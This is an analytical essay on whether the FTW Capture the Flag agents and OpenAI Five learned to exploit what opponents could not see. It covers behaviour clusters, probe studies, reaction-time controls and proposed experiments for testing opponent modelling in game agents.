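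The choice of opponent also makes these games weaker evidence that the agents camped to stay hidden. Jaderberg and colleagues note that the scripted bots have access to the entire game state and the map layout, while agents and humans play from images. Bot 3 may not have made full use of this information, since the bots' settings include a reaction time and a level of alertness. But the agents still camped against Bot 3, even though staying out of its sight would not have helped much if it sometimes used the positions of hidden players.

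The first level of evidence supports waiting in the opponent's base, but not an ambush there. The calculation above also gives a reason to doubt that camping depends on hiding, since the camper gains a head start on the flag even if both opponents know where the camper is. Hiding could still improve the tactic, because a hidden camper would be tagged less often.

### Defence and following

Agents discovered opponent base camping early in training. Teammate following became very common midway through and then mostly disappeared, while home base defence increased again towards the end.

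Over the same period, the agents' internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag fell from a high early level, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag both doubled. Jaderberg and colleagues connect the late rise in home base defence with the larger penalty. This is plausible, since an agent that loses more from an opposing capture has more reason to stay near its flag. But the agents were also improving in other ways, and nobody reports training agents with the old penalty to see whether they defended less.

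Defence offers a better opportunity for an ambush than camping. An opponent must enter the base room to take the flag, usually through one of a few doorways, and a defender beside the door could tag the intruder before being seen. A defender in plain view can also protect the flag, by winning the exchange of shots or by keeping the opponent out. FTW agents hit with 80 per cent of their tag attempts, compared with 48 per cent for humans, so they would often have won without surprise. The cluster for home base defence includes both kinds of defender.

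By the end of training, the memories that the agents recalled most often were ones they had stored at the entrances to the two bases. Jaderberg and colleagues presume that this helped with navigation. On an unfamiliar map, an agent must learn where the entrances are before it can carry flags through them quickly, so it would need these memories even if it never waited beside an entrance as a defender.

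An agent following a teammate who carries the flag can come round the corner and tag an opponent who attacks the carrier. To the opponent this can look like bait, but the carrier has to run home with or without an escort, so it isn't being exposed to draw an attack. The follower can also pick up the flag at once if an opponent tags the carrier. This would have earned especially high rewards while the weight on pick-ups was large, which may be part of why following became common, although following peaked later than that weight did.

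Following is slower than camping because a pair that runs home together must also run back together, so it scores every 2*T* seconds instead of every *T*. DeepMind's post about the project, *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), reports that following fell out of favour as agents learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. The calculation suggests this could mean that one agent carries the flag while the other gets into position for the next one.

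### DeepMind's wording and the press

Neither the preprint nor the 2019 post describes any of these behaviours as an ambush, bait or hiding. The preprint mentions "evading opponents" only in its summary of what Capture the Flag involves. It also plots what it calls the agent's surprise, which is the gap *D* between the slow network's prediction and the fast network's version. This shows when events departed from what the agent's own network predicted, not when the agent surprised an opponent.

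DeepMind's stronger claim is that the behaviours are human-like. Jaderberg and colleagues compared how often each behaviour cluster occurred in human play and in agents' play at different stages of training, and found that humans most resembled the FTW agent after 200,000 games. The agents overtook strong human players at around that point, less than halfway through training. The agents that DeepMind evaluated at the end had moved away from human habits, so explaining their tactics in human terms is a little riskier.

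*Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) is the peer-reviewed account, published in *Science*. DeepMind's post describes a group of agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, the most useful addition for judging tactics. These agents tagged opponents about as often as humans did but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. If surprise attacks had been their main advantage, they would probably have tagged opponents more often than humans did. The results fit better with a team that wins by moving flags efficiently, though tag counts do not measure how many tags caught an opponent unaware.

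Press reports described the tactics in more psychological terms. Techyes lists following teammates "so you can gang up on the enemy" among the strategies the agents learned. Techyes added the purpose itself, and the agents had mostly stopped following teammates by the end of training. A Kotaku passage quoted in the MetaFilter thread *Skynet begins to learn at a geometric rate. It becomes self-aware* describes one agent racing to the enemy base while its teammate carries the flag home, "knowing" that the flag will reappear as soon as the teammate scores. This explains well why camping works, but the supposed knowledge is of a game rule, and an agent could act on it without any idea of what its opponents know.

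The researchers used questions like "Do I have the flag?" to probe the agents' internal states. The agents learned from images and rewards, and nobody trained them to answer these questions. Kotaku also reports, incorrectly, that the agents arrived at such tactics by checking the questions against the points they were scoring.

OpenAI Five had beaten OG about seven weeks before PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* reported that no computer had previously been good enough at complex social interactions, "like predicting how others will behave", to win at multiplayer games. Predicting other players would help an agent set an ambush, but camping requires very little prediction. The agent only needs to expect that a teammate with the flag will head home, which nearly every teammate in 450,000 games would have done.

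## What the For The Win agents knew about players out of view

The For The Win (FTW) agents received much less information about hidden players than OpenAI Five did. When an opponent stepped behind a wall, it vanished from the agent's image, and the input did not include its last position or how long it had been out of view. An agent could learn from the flag display that an opponent had taken its flag, but not where that opponent was. It had to rely on memory for anything more about hidden players. Jaderberg and colleagues trained probes on the agents' memory to find out what it contained.

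### Two hundred yes-or-no facts

The researchers wrote 40 questions about the game and took the true answers from the game engine. They tested each question at five points, from 20 frames before the present to 20 frames after it, for a total of 200 features. If a frame is one of the agent's 15 steps a second, these points reach only 1.3 seconds into the past or future. A probe for whether the agent saw its teammate recently therefore gives little evidence of whether it remembers a player who left its view ten seconds ago.

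Each probe was a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the answer is yes:

*P*(yes) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ))

Here the *h*ᵢ are the numbers in the agent's two LSTMs, and training the probe sets the weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *b*. A probe this simple can detect a fact only if the network stores it in a fairly direct form. It also misses anything in the agent's external memory that the agent has not recently read back. Jaderberg and colleagues used 4.5 million game situations, equivalent to 1,000 games played by one agent, and tested each probe on games it had not trained on.

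DeepMind's researchers scored the probes by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that a probe gives a higher probability to a random moment when the fact it is predicting is true than to a random moment when it is false, so guessing scores 50 per cent and a perfect probe scores 100. Accuracy would be misleading for rare facts. If both flags are on the ground in 2 per cent of moments, a probe that always answers no is 98 per cent accurate, but its AUC is 50 per cent.

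One fact the probe tested for was "both flags are stray", meaning both teams' flags have been dropped away from their bases. The probe scored 91 per cent on the FTW agent and 70 per cent on an agent trained by self-play. Jaderberg and colleagues give this as an example of how well the FTW agent's state captured the past. The two agents differed in their memory, rewards and training opponents, so the comparison doesn't show which of these produced the gap.

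When a fact is rare, a probe that scores 91 per cent can also be wrong most of the times it flags that fact. Such a probe might detect 83 per cent of the moments when the fact is true and raise false alarms in 17 per cent of the others. If the fact is true in 20 moments out of 1,000, the probe flags about 17 of those and 167 of the other 980, so only about one flag in eleven is correct.

### Teammates and opponents

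In their text, Jaderberg and colleagues discuss questions about flags, bases, tagging and the teammate, but none about what an opponent can see or knows. They also report no result there for the position of a hidden opponent. The probing study therefore offers no support for the fourth level of evidence, that an agent represents what its opponents know or expect.

In the closest results, the researchers found single neurons that tracked whether the agent's teammate held the opponents' flag and whether an opponent held the agent's own flag. They counted a neuron as highly selective if a single threshold on its activity predicted a fact with more than 97 per cent accuracy over 100 games against Bot 3. The FTW agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. That accuracy would mean little for a fact that is true less than 3 per cent of the time, but teammates presumably carry the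 flag more often than that.

A flag carrier is often out of view, so these neurons carry information about hidden players. But the agent could get this information from the screen. If the display shows that someone has taken the opponents' flag and the agent doesn't have it, the teammate must have it. Jaderberg and colleagues also measured how much a small change in each pixel would alter a neuron's activity. In their example, the neuron for an opponent holding a flag was sensitive first to the carrier, then to both opponents, and finally to the information on the screen after the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned.

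An agent can wait for an opposing flag carrier in the opponents' base without knowing where the carrier is. The agent needs only the flag display, which shows that an opponent has the flag, and the rule that the carrier must bring it to that base to score, although a person who did the same would seem to be tracking the carrier.

The agents may also have remembered opponents they had just seen. DeepMind's training algorithm worked on stretches of 100 steps, or 6.7 seconds, about three times as long as OpenAI Five's windows. Training could therefore in principle have directly reinforced remembering an opponent behind a wall for a few seconds, if that helped an agent win a tag, but it is not known whether this happened.

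The agents' input did not include what other agents were seeing, and IEEE Spectrum reported that they had no way of knowing it. But an agent could sometimes work it out, because an opponent with its back turned cannot see who is behind it. This would have been difficult at long range because the agent's image was small. An opponent half a map unit wide (an assumed size) and five map units away would take up only about four pixels of the image's 84-pixel width.

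### Information the agents may not have used

Information that a probe can detect may not affect the agent's choices. For example, after an opponent crosses a corridor and disappears, traces of the image will remain in the LSTMs for a while. A probe may learn to detect these traces even if the agent would have walked down the corridor whether or not it had seen the opponent.

Some of this happens without any learning, because even a recurrent network with random weights keeps traces of its recent input. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore also probed an untrained agent. If a fact becomes easier to read from the network's state after training, that is better evidence that the fact was useful.

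The agents' knowledge of players out of view may not have helped them choose actions. The researchers describe the agents' knowledge as emerging purely from reinforcement learning, but training included two extra tasks. In one, the network predicted upcoming rewards from short sequences of images, and in the other it learned to cause changes in parts of the image. Either task could have led the network to store facts about flags or other players that its policy made little use of.

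The same difficulty arises with other game-playing systems. Researchers and commentators had suggested that AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, used concepts that people consider important, but it was unclear how its network captured them. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues used probes to study AlphaZero in the board game Hex.

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran, 2026) gives more direct evidence that information about the opponent is useful. It measured the effect of adding an opponent model to agents in two-player games where the players compete for resources and see only part of the map. The model used an opponent's movements to produce a map of where that opponent was probably heading. Some training runs failed in three of four set-ups without the model, and none failed with it. Agents with the model also did better against an unfamiliar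 opponent that was collecting resources, but they lost this advantage against one that had full information and chased them.

Petran's results suggest that predicting where hidden opponents were going might have helped an FTW agent, but not that it learned to do so. An agent can also predict an opponent's goal without representing what the opponent knows. For example, it could correctly predict that an opponent will run to the flag room without considering whether that opponent has seen the agent.

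### What the agents recalled

Jaderberg and colleagues also studied what information the FTW agents used by recording when an agent wrote a memory to its external memory and when it read that memory back. On 1,000 generated maps, they compared how often agents read memories from each location with how often the agents would have done so by picking at random from places they had already visited.

Across these maps, the trained agents tended to recall memories from around the two base entrances. In one example game, an agent exploring a new map at first recalled its own recent path, but later, in almost the same situation, it recalled entering the opponents' base. This change fits the researchers' view that the memories helped with navigation, since an agent cannot recall an entrance until it has found one.

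The evidence for guarding is weaker. A defender needs to know where intruders can come in, so it would also have reason to recall the entrance to its own base. A defender has less use for the entrance to the opponents' base, though an agent camping there might watch for a returning flag carrier. The analysis records where an agent was when it wrote a memory but not what the memory contained, which could have been the position of a doorway or an opponent coming through it.

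Jaderberg and colleagues average their results over whole games, which combines different situations. A defender would recall the entrance to its own base while waiting inside, whereas a flag carrier would recall it on the way home. Dividing the results by situation might make it clearer how the agents used these memories.

### Speed and accuracy at close range

An agent that comes round a corner and immediately tags a person may just have aimed and fired faster than the person, even if it seems to have expected them to be there.

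| Measure | FTW agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Share of tag attempts that hit | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made from more than 5 map units away | 0.5% | 17% |

The times come from games against Bot 3 on indoor maps and include only opponents within 1.5 map units. The average for successful tags can be shorter than the average for all attempts because it leaves out misses, which may have come later on average.

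Jaderberg and colleagues caution that these figures are only proxies for reaction time. They could partly reflect anticipation, since an agent already facing a doorway when an opponent came through would record a short time. But for both agents and humans, opponents came within 5 degrees of the centre of view in under 200 milliseconds on average. Most of the gap between agents and humans therefore seems to arise after the player is roughly facing the opponent, which suggests faster firing more than better anticipation.

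Suppose a human and an agent meet at a corner and see each other at the same moment. If both took their average time to fire, each fired once and one hit decided the encounter, the agent would always fire first and would win 80 per cent of encounters without needing to hide. The human would fire in the other 20 per cent and win about 10 per cent of all encounters (0.2 × 0.48). To fire at the same moment as the agent, the human would have to see it about 0.3 seconds before it saw them.

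The agents' poor aim at long range could also have made them seem to prefer ambushes. Almost all their tags came from within 5 map units, a range at which players often meet at corners and doorways. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that humans did better at a distance because they had a sharper image and finer control. The agents could turn by only two amounts in each direction.

### Slower and less accurate agents

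To test how much the agents depended on tagging accuracy, the researchers discarded some of their successful tags without retraining the agents. At 80 per cent accuracy, the agents won essentially all their games against Bot 3, and at 40 per cent, a little below the human level, they still won 90 per cent of them. With accuracy similar to humans', they won more often than humans did, but their average lead in flags was about the same. Accuracy therefore explains a good part of their advantage, but not all of it.

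The response-time test is harder to interpret. The researchers slowed the agents by randomly blocking their attempts to tag, which also changes how they play in other ways. The agents' win rate held up until their average time to a successful tag reached 375 milliseconds, and dropped to 85 per cent at 448 milliseconds. Even that slower time is well below the human average of 627 milliseconds.

DeepMind's later experiment was better because the agents could learn to play with its 267-millisecond delay. If these agents otherwise responded as fast as the original ones, they would have taken about 258 + 267 = 525 milliseconds to attempt a tag, close to the human figure. Jaderberg and colleagues report that strong human players won 21 per cent of games against them and intermediate players 12 per cent.

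In the original tournament, pairs of humans never beat a pair of FTW agents, and on average captured 16 fewer flags per game. A human with an agent as a teammate won 5 per cent of the time. The delay probably made the agents easier to beat, but the two sets of games may have differed in other ways.

These controls show that the agents had strengths besides quick, accurate tagging, but not what those strengths were. Efficient routes and good coordination could account for the wins that remained. Staying out of sight could also have contributed, and neither experiment changed what opponents could see.

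### The professional testers

DeepMind also checked whether people could exploit the agents if they had time to study them. Two professional testers learned to beat the agents on one map. Unlike the tournament players, the testers could tell each other what they saw, while each agent had only its own view.

The agents had not trained on that map. The testers worked out the agents' routes in exploratory games and then coordinated their flag runs to avoid them. IEEE Spectrum notes that this result appeared in a supplementary document rather than in the *Science* paper.

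Jaderberg and colleagues report that, after twelve hours of practice, the testers won 25 per cent of games on changing maps and drew 6.3 per cent, which means the agents won nearly 69 per cent. These percentages would fit four wins and one draw in 16 games, but also larger numbers of games. If there were only 16, the testers' underlying win rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7 to 52 per cent.

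The testers' winning strategy in effect used the agents' limited view. An agent in one corridor cannot see a tester carrying a flag along another, so avoiding the agents' routes hides the carrier. It also keeps the carrier away from the agents, so an agent that learned the carrier's exact position might still have been too far away to catch up. DeepMind did not test this. The researchers do not describe the testers creeping up behind agents, hiding beside doorways or using one player as bait.

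The result also hints that the agents may not have been good at predicting where opponents they could not see would go. The display showed the agents when a tester had taken their flag. If they were good at predicting a hidden carrier's likely path, they should sometimes have left their usual routes to cut the carrier off, which would have made the testers' plan less reliable. Alternatively, they may have tried, but the map had too many routes for two agents to cover.

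Jaderberg and colleagues report that testers also played against the agents with the 267-millisecond delay and won 30 per cent of games. The small difference from 25 per cent suggests that quick reactions were not the main reason the testers lost on changing maps, although with so few games the difference could easily be due to chance.

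## How to test whether an agent exploits what opponents cannot see

For the second level of evidence, researchers can use replays to check whether an agent's attacks succeed more often when its opponents cannot see them coming. For the third and fourth levels, they need the agent itself, because they have to change what the opponent can see, or change the agent's network, and watch what the agent does.

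### Counting kills in replays

Suppose OpenAI Five makes 40 kills in a set of games, and in 24 of them (60 per cent) the victim's team could not see the attacker until just before the attack. (These numbers are invented.) If heroes approaching any fight are unseen 55 per cent of the time, we would expect 22 such kills even if hiding made no difference, only two fewer than the agent made. Chance alone would produce 24 or more about a third of the time, so this result would be weak evidence that the agent uses the fog to ambush opponents.

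Detecting an excess of five percentage points at two standard errors would take about 400 kills, or more if many of them came from the same few fights. A larger excess would take fewer kills to detect, and about 25 would be enough if 75 per cent of kills came from the fog.

Because an attack reveals the attacker, the analyst should check whether the attacker was visible to the enemy a second or two before the first hit or spell, rather than at the moment of the kill. The analyst should also count every approach to within a fixed distance of an enemy, whether or not a fight followed. Otherwise the count leaves out enemies who saw the attacker and ran away, the cases where being seen mattered most.

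Replay files contain the data needed for this test. *WARDS* (Pedrassoli Chitayat, Kokkinakis and colleagues, 2020) used replays of 2,162 professional matches, played between January and August 2019, to extract every unit's position and whether the other team could see it. OpenAI Five played OG during that period, so these matches could show how often human professionals attacked from the fog in similar versions of the game.

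*WARDS* set out to value each ward. Its score credits a ward if an enemy hero dies within 45 seconds of being detected by it, which is roughly the time a hero needs to cross the map. In professional games, a team's total score rose by 50 or more 10,137 times, and in 84 per cent of those cases its wealth grew by over 1,000 gold a minute. The figure for an older score was about 68 per cent. However, kills raise both the ward score and the team's gold. Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues also do not report how often a team's wealth grows that fast at other times, so their result lacks a baseline, as does the 60 per cent figure on its own.

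The baseline for visibility also changes during a game. For *Computer Vision for MOBA Analytics* (2026), Carvalho, Oliveira and colleagues recorded all 144 matches of The International 2025 from both teams' views and trained a detector to find players on the minimap, the small map in the corner of the screen. They counted a player as visible when their icon appeared on the opponents' minimap. Winning and losing teams were about equally visible early on, but after about 20 minutes the winners became more visible, perhaps because they could move into contested areas.

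A team that is ahead may be seen more often and still make more kills, which can hide any benefit it gets from fog. The table splits the invented example into 100 approaches made while the teams were level and 100 made while the attackers were ahead.

| Situation | Unseen approaches that led to a kill | Seen approaches that led to a kill |
|---|---|---|
| Teams level | 8 of 70 (11%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
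| Attackers ahead | 16 of 40 (40%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| All | 24 of 110 (22%) | 16 of 90 (18%) |

In each situation, an unseen approach is about 1.7 times as likely to end in a kill as a seen one. When the situations are combined, the ratio is only 1.2, because most of the kills happened while the attackers were ahead and easier to see. In many games OpenAI Five was ahead much of the time, so an analyst would need to compare approaches made at similar times and with similar leads. The number of heroes on each side, the victim's health and the distance to the nearest friendly tower also matter.

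The video method's detector found about 91 per cent of the icons in its test images, and most of its errors came when icons overlapped or covered one another. Heroes crowd together in fights, so the detector would tend to miss visible attackers when the analyst needs to know who was visible. The visibility data in replay files avoid this problem.

Neither method shows whether a human victim noticed an attacker who was in view. Carvalho and colleagues mention earlier research that predicted team fights from players' camera positions. An analyst could use those positions to distinguish attackers the victim's team could not see from attackers the victim was not looking at.

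### Changing only what the opponent can see

A test of the third level starts from a saved moment in a game. The agent's hero is near some trees beside a lane, and an enemy hero is walking towards them. The researcher runs the game on from that moment many times in each of three versions:

- there is no enemy ward;
- an enemy ward covers the trees, and the agent's team has detected it;
- an enemy ward covers the trees, but the agent's team has not detected it.

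If the agent accounts for what the opponent can see, it should change its behaviour only when the ward is detected. It might wait behind the trees in 60 of 100 runs with no ward, about 60 with the undetected ward and 20 with the detected one (these numbers are also invented). If it waits equally often in all three versions, its choice in this situation doesn't depend on the ward's view.

The undetected ward also provides a check on the experiment. At the first timestep, the agent's input should be the same as with no ward, so the policy should give exactly the same probabilities. Any difference would mean the agent was receiving hidden information, a reasonable concern because the system's developers once had to remove "cheating" observations. Later differences could arise without hidden information, because the opponents may react to what their ward reveals and the agent may respond to them.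 The researcher can prevent this by making the opponents follow the same fixed path in every run.

A detected ward can change the agent's behaviour for several reasons that have nothing to do with being seen:

- It carries a bounty, so the hero may leave the trees to destroy it. A useful comparison is a detected ward at the same distance that does not overlook the trees.
- The agent's team usually needs a sentry ward to detect it. The sentry ward should be present in all three versions, out of range of the enemy ward in the third.
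- In training, enemy heroes may often have been near their wards, so the agent may have learned to avoid wards as a sign of danger.
- The agent's memory will contain no trace of a ward that suddenly appears. Starting each run half a minute earlier gives the memory time to adjust.

The danger explanation is the hardest to exclude. A researcher can test it by leaving the ward in place and changing whether a row of trees blocks its view of the hiding place. An agent that merely avoids wards should stay away in both cases, while an agent that responds to what the ward can see should return when the trees block the view. The researcher should repeat the test in many places, since the policy may have learned a separate habit for each well-known spot.

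In Capture the Flag, the researcher could turn an opponent to face towards or away from the agent. This test is less informative, because an opponent facing away cannot immediately fire back, so the agent might attack from behind because it is safer, without considering what the opponent sees.

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple test of this kind, based on experiments with chimpanzees. The agent moved around a small grid that contained one piece of food and a dominant rival. It earned 1,000 points for eating food the rival could not see and lost 1,000 for eating food the rival could see. The researchers then tested it on every allowed starting arrangement. The best agent ate the food 93 per cent of the time when the rival could not see it, and left it alone 99 per cent of the time when the rival could.

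This is good evidence of the third level in that small world. But the reward depended on what the rival could see, and the agent trained on the same task for 20 million steps. OpenAI Five would have had to learn the value of hiding indirectly, from its effect on kills, gold and wins. The rival's view was also much simpler to work out than an opponent's view in Dota 2, because the grid had no obstacles and the agent needed to know only where the food and the rival were and which way the rival faced.

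### Testing what the agent represents

To test for the fourth level, the researcher can compare two runs that look the same now, except that in one the victim glimpsed the attacker ten seconds ago. An attacker that represents what the victim knows should be less willing to wait where it is in the run with the glimpse.

The behaviour could still come from a memorised rule, such as "after meeting an enemy, wait somewhere else". *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) showed how misleading a high score can be. In its game, two treats of different sizes go into boxes and may then change places, while a wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent can therefore have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat. The player has to pick the best box that the opponent won't choose.

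Neural networks trained on labelled examples chose correctly at least 97 per cent of the time under the conditions they had trained on. Under new conditions, they did well when the best choice followed the same pattern as before, and poorly otherwise. A fair test therefore needs combinations of conditions that the agent has never encountered. These are difficult to find for OpenAI Five because its self-play games were so numerous and varied that it is hard to tell which situations were new to it.

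*A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) uses a similar game to study which abilities a neural network can learn from a narrow set of experiences. It starts with a rule-based player that succeeds at the game, then replaces the player's parts with neural networks one at a time.

A probe can test more directly whether the network represents what the victim knows. The researcher would train the probe on the network's memory to predict whether the victim has recently seen the attacker, then test it only on moments when the victim can no longer see the attacker. If the test included other moments, a probe that only detects whether the victim can see the attacker now would get most answers right.

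The probe also needs a comparison with a similar classifier that receives the raw inputs from the past ten seconds. If both do equally well, the memory may contain only leftover traces of the input. Labash and colleagues made a similar comparison in their food game by training a simple classifier on each layer of the network to predict whether the rival could see the food. Accuracy rose from the raw input to a peak around the last convolutional layer and the LSTM, so the network had made this information easier to extract. They did not test whether changing the information changed the agent's choice.

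To do that, the researcher would edit the memory while the game runs. If the memory is a list of numbers *h* and the probe's weights are *w*, the edited memory is

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*

where α sets the size of the change. Without the glimpse, this edit should make the agent act more as it does after a real one. The distance between two sets of action probabilities, *p* and *q*, is

*D*(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σₐ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|

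which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no actions. The edit has worked if it brings the agent's probabilities closer to those after a real glimpse, and if a random change of the same size usually does not.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied this procedure to three language models in games with hidden information. In one set of games, a model and its opponent each repeatedly chose between two actions, and the model could not see the opponent's strategy. In a simplified poker game, it could not see the opponents' cards. Probes predicted such hidden facts better than simple baselines did. For the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, a linear classifier given only the raw information stayed near chance, so the models had computed something that was not easy to read from their input.

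Editing the models' internal states had a weaker effect. In the repeated games, edits towards a different opponent strategy moved the model's choices in the right direction in about 70 per cent of 300 trials, against 50 per cent by chance. In poker, edits to one of the models, gpt-oss 20B, worked about as often as chance. The opponent's strategy was also the one fact that the raw-information classifier predicted almost as well as the probe, so the clearest effect involved something close to a count of the opponent's past moves.

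An agent may still use the information even if an edit fails, because the probe may have found a different copy from the one the policy uses. But the results make it risky to infer anything about an agent's choices from a probe alone. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a maze with no opponent and nothing hidden. Before the model began to reason, a probe detected with 100 per cent accuracy whether it had picked up a key, but the edits tested gave only limited control over its actions.

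These studies tested what a model represents about the world or its opponent, but not about what the opponent knows. *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) comes closer to testing the latter. In this game, players cannot capture pieces. They move their own to see more of the board, and score by guessing where the opponent's king is. Murphy trained a network to predict both that king's location and which squares the opponent could see. Simple agents that used the predicted visibility to hide their own king lowered their opponents' scores.

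Those agents hide because Murphy programmed them to move the king to the square with the lowest predicted visibility. A stronger agent received the network's internal representation instead of a rule for hiding, and learned its moves by reinforcement learning. It beat all the simple agents. Murphy did not edit its representation, however, so it isn't clear whether the agent used the information about what the opponent could see. Editing the representation to find out would be a good small-scale version of the third design. To reach the fourth level, the researcher would also need to separate what the opponent can see from what it believes.

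Some programs represent such knowledge explicitly. According to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), earlier search methods for games such as fog-of-war chess had to work through layers of knowledge, including how much the opponent knows about what the agent knows. OpenAI Five and the FTW agents had no such step built in, so researchers would have to look for any equivalent inside their learned networks.

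### Which tests are still possible

Replay counts are the easiest test to run. Berner and colleagues say that full game replays can be downloaded from OpenAI's website. The two games against OG contain too few kills to detect a small benefit from fog, but might be enough to detect a large one. Replays from the public Arena, if they survive, would provide far more kills. For comparison with human teams, *Off The Beaten Lane* (2017) notes that public Dota 2 replays let analysts reconstruct which players were visible and when. The 288 videos that Carvalho and colleagues recorded are also public, but show a much later version of the game.

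The other two designs require the trained networks, and it is unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI or DeepMind has access to them. OpenAI Five would also need a matching version of Dota 2, since OpenAI switched it to version 7.21d only eight days before the OG match. Training a replacement would be expensive, since OpenAI Five trained for 180 days and used up to 1,536 graphics processors just to update the network, with many more machines to play the games.

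Smaller experiments are much more practical. The code for InfoChess, Standoff and the food game's simulator is public. A researcher could add wards to a small game, train agents by self-play without any reward for hiding, and run the three-ward test. If the agents regularly learned to avoid the view of known wards, it would be more plausible that OpenAI Five had learned to do so too, but only a test of OpenAI Five itself could confirm it.
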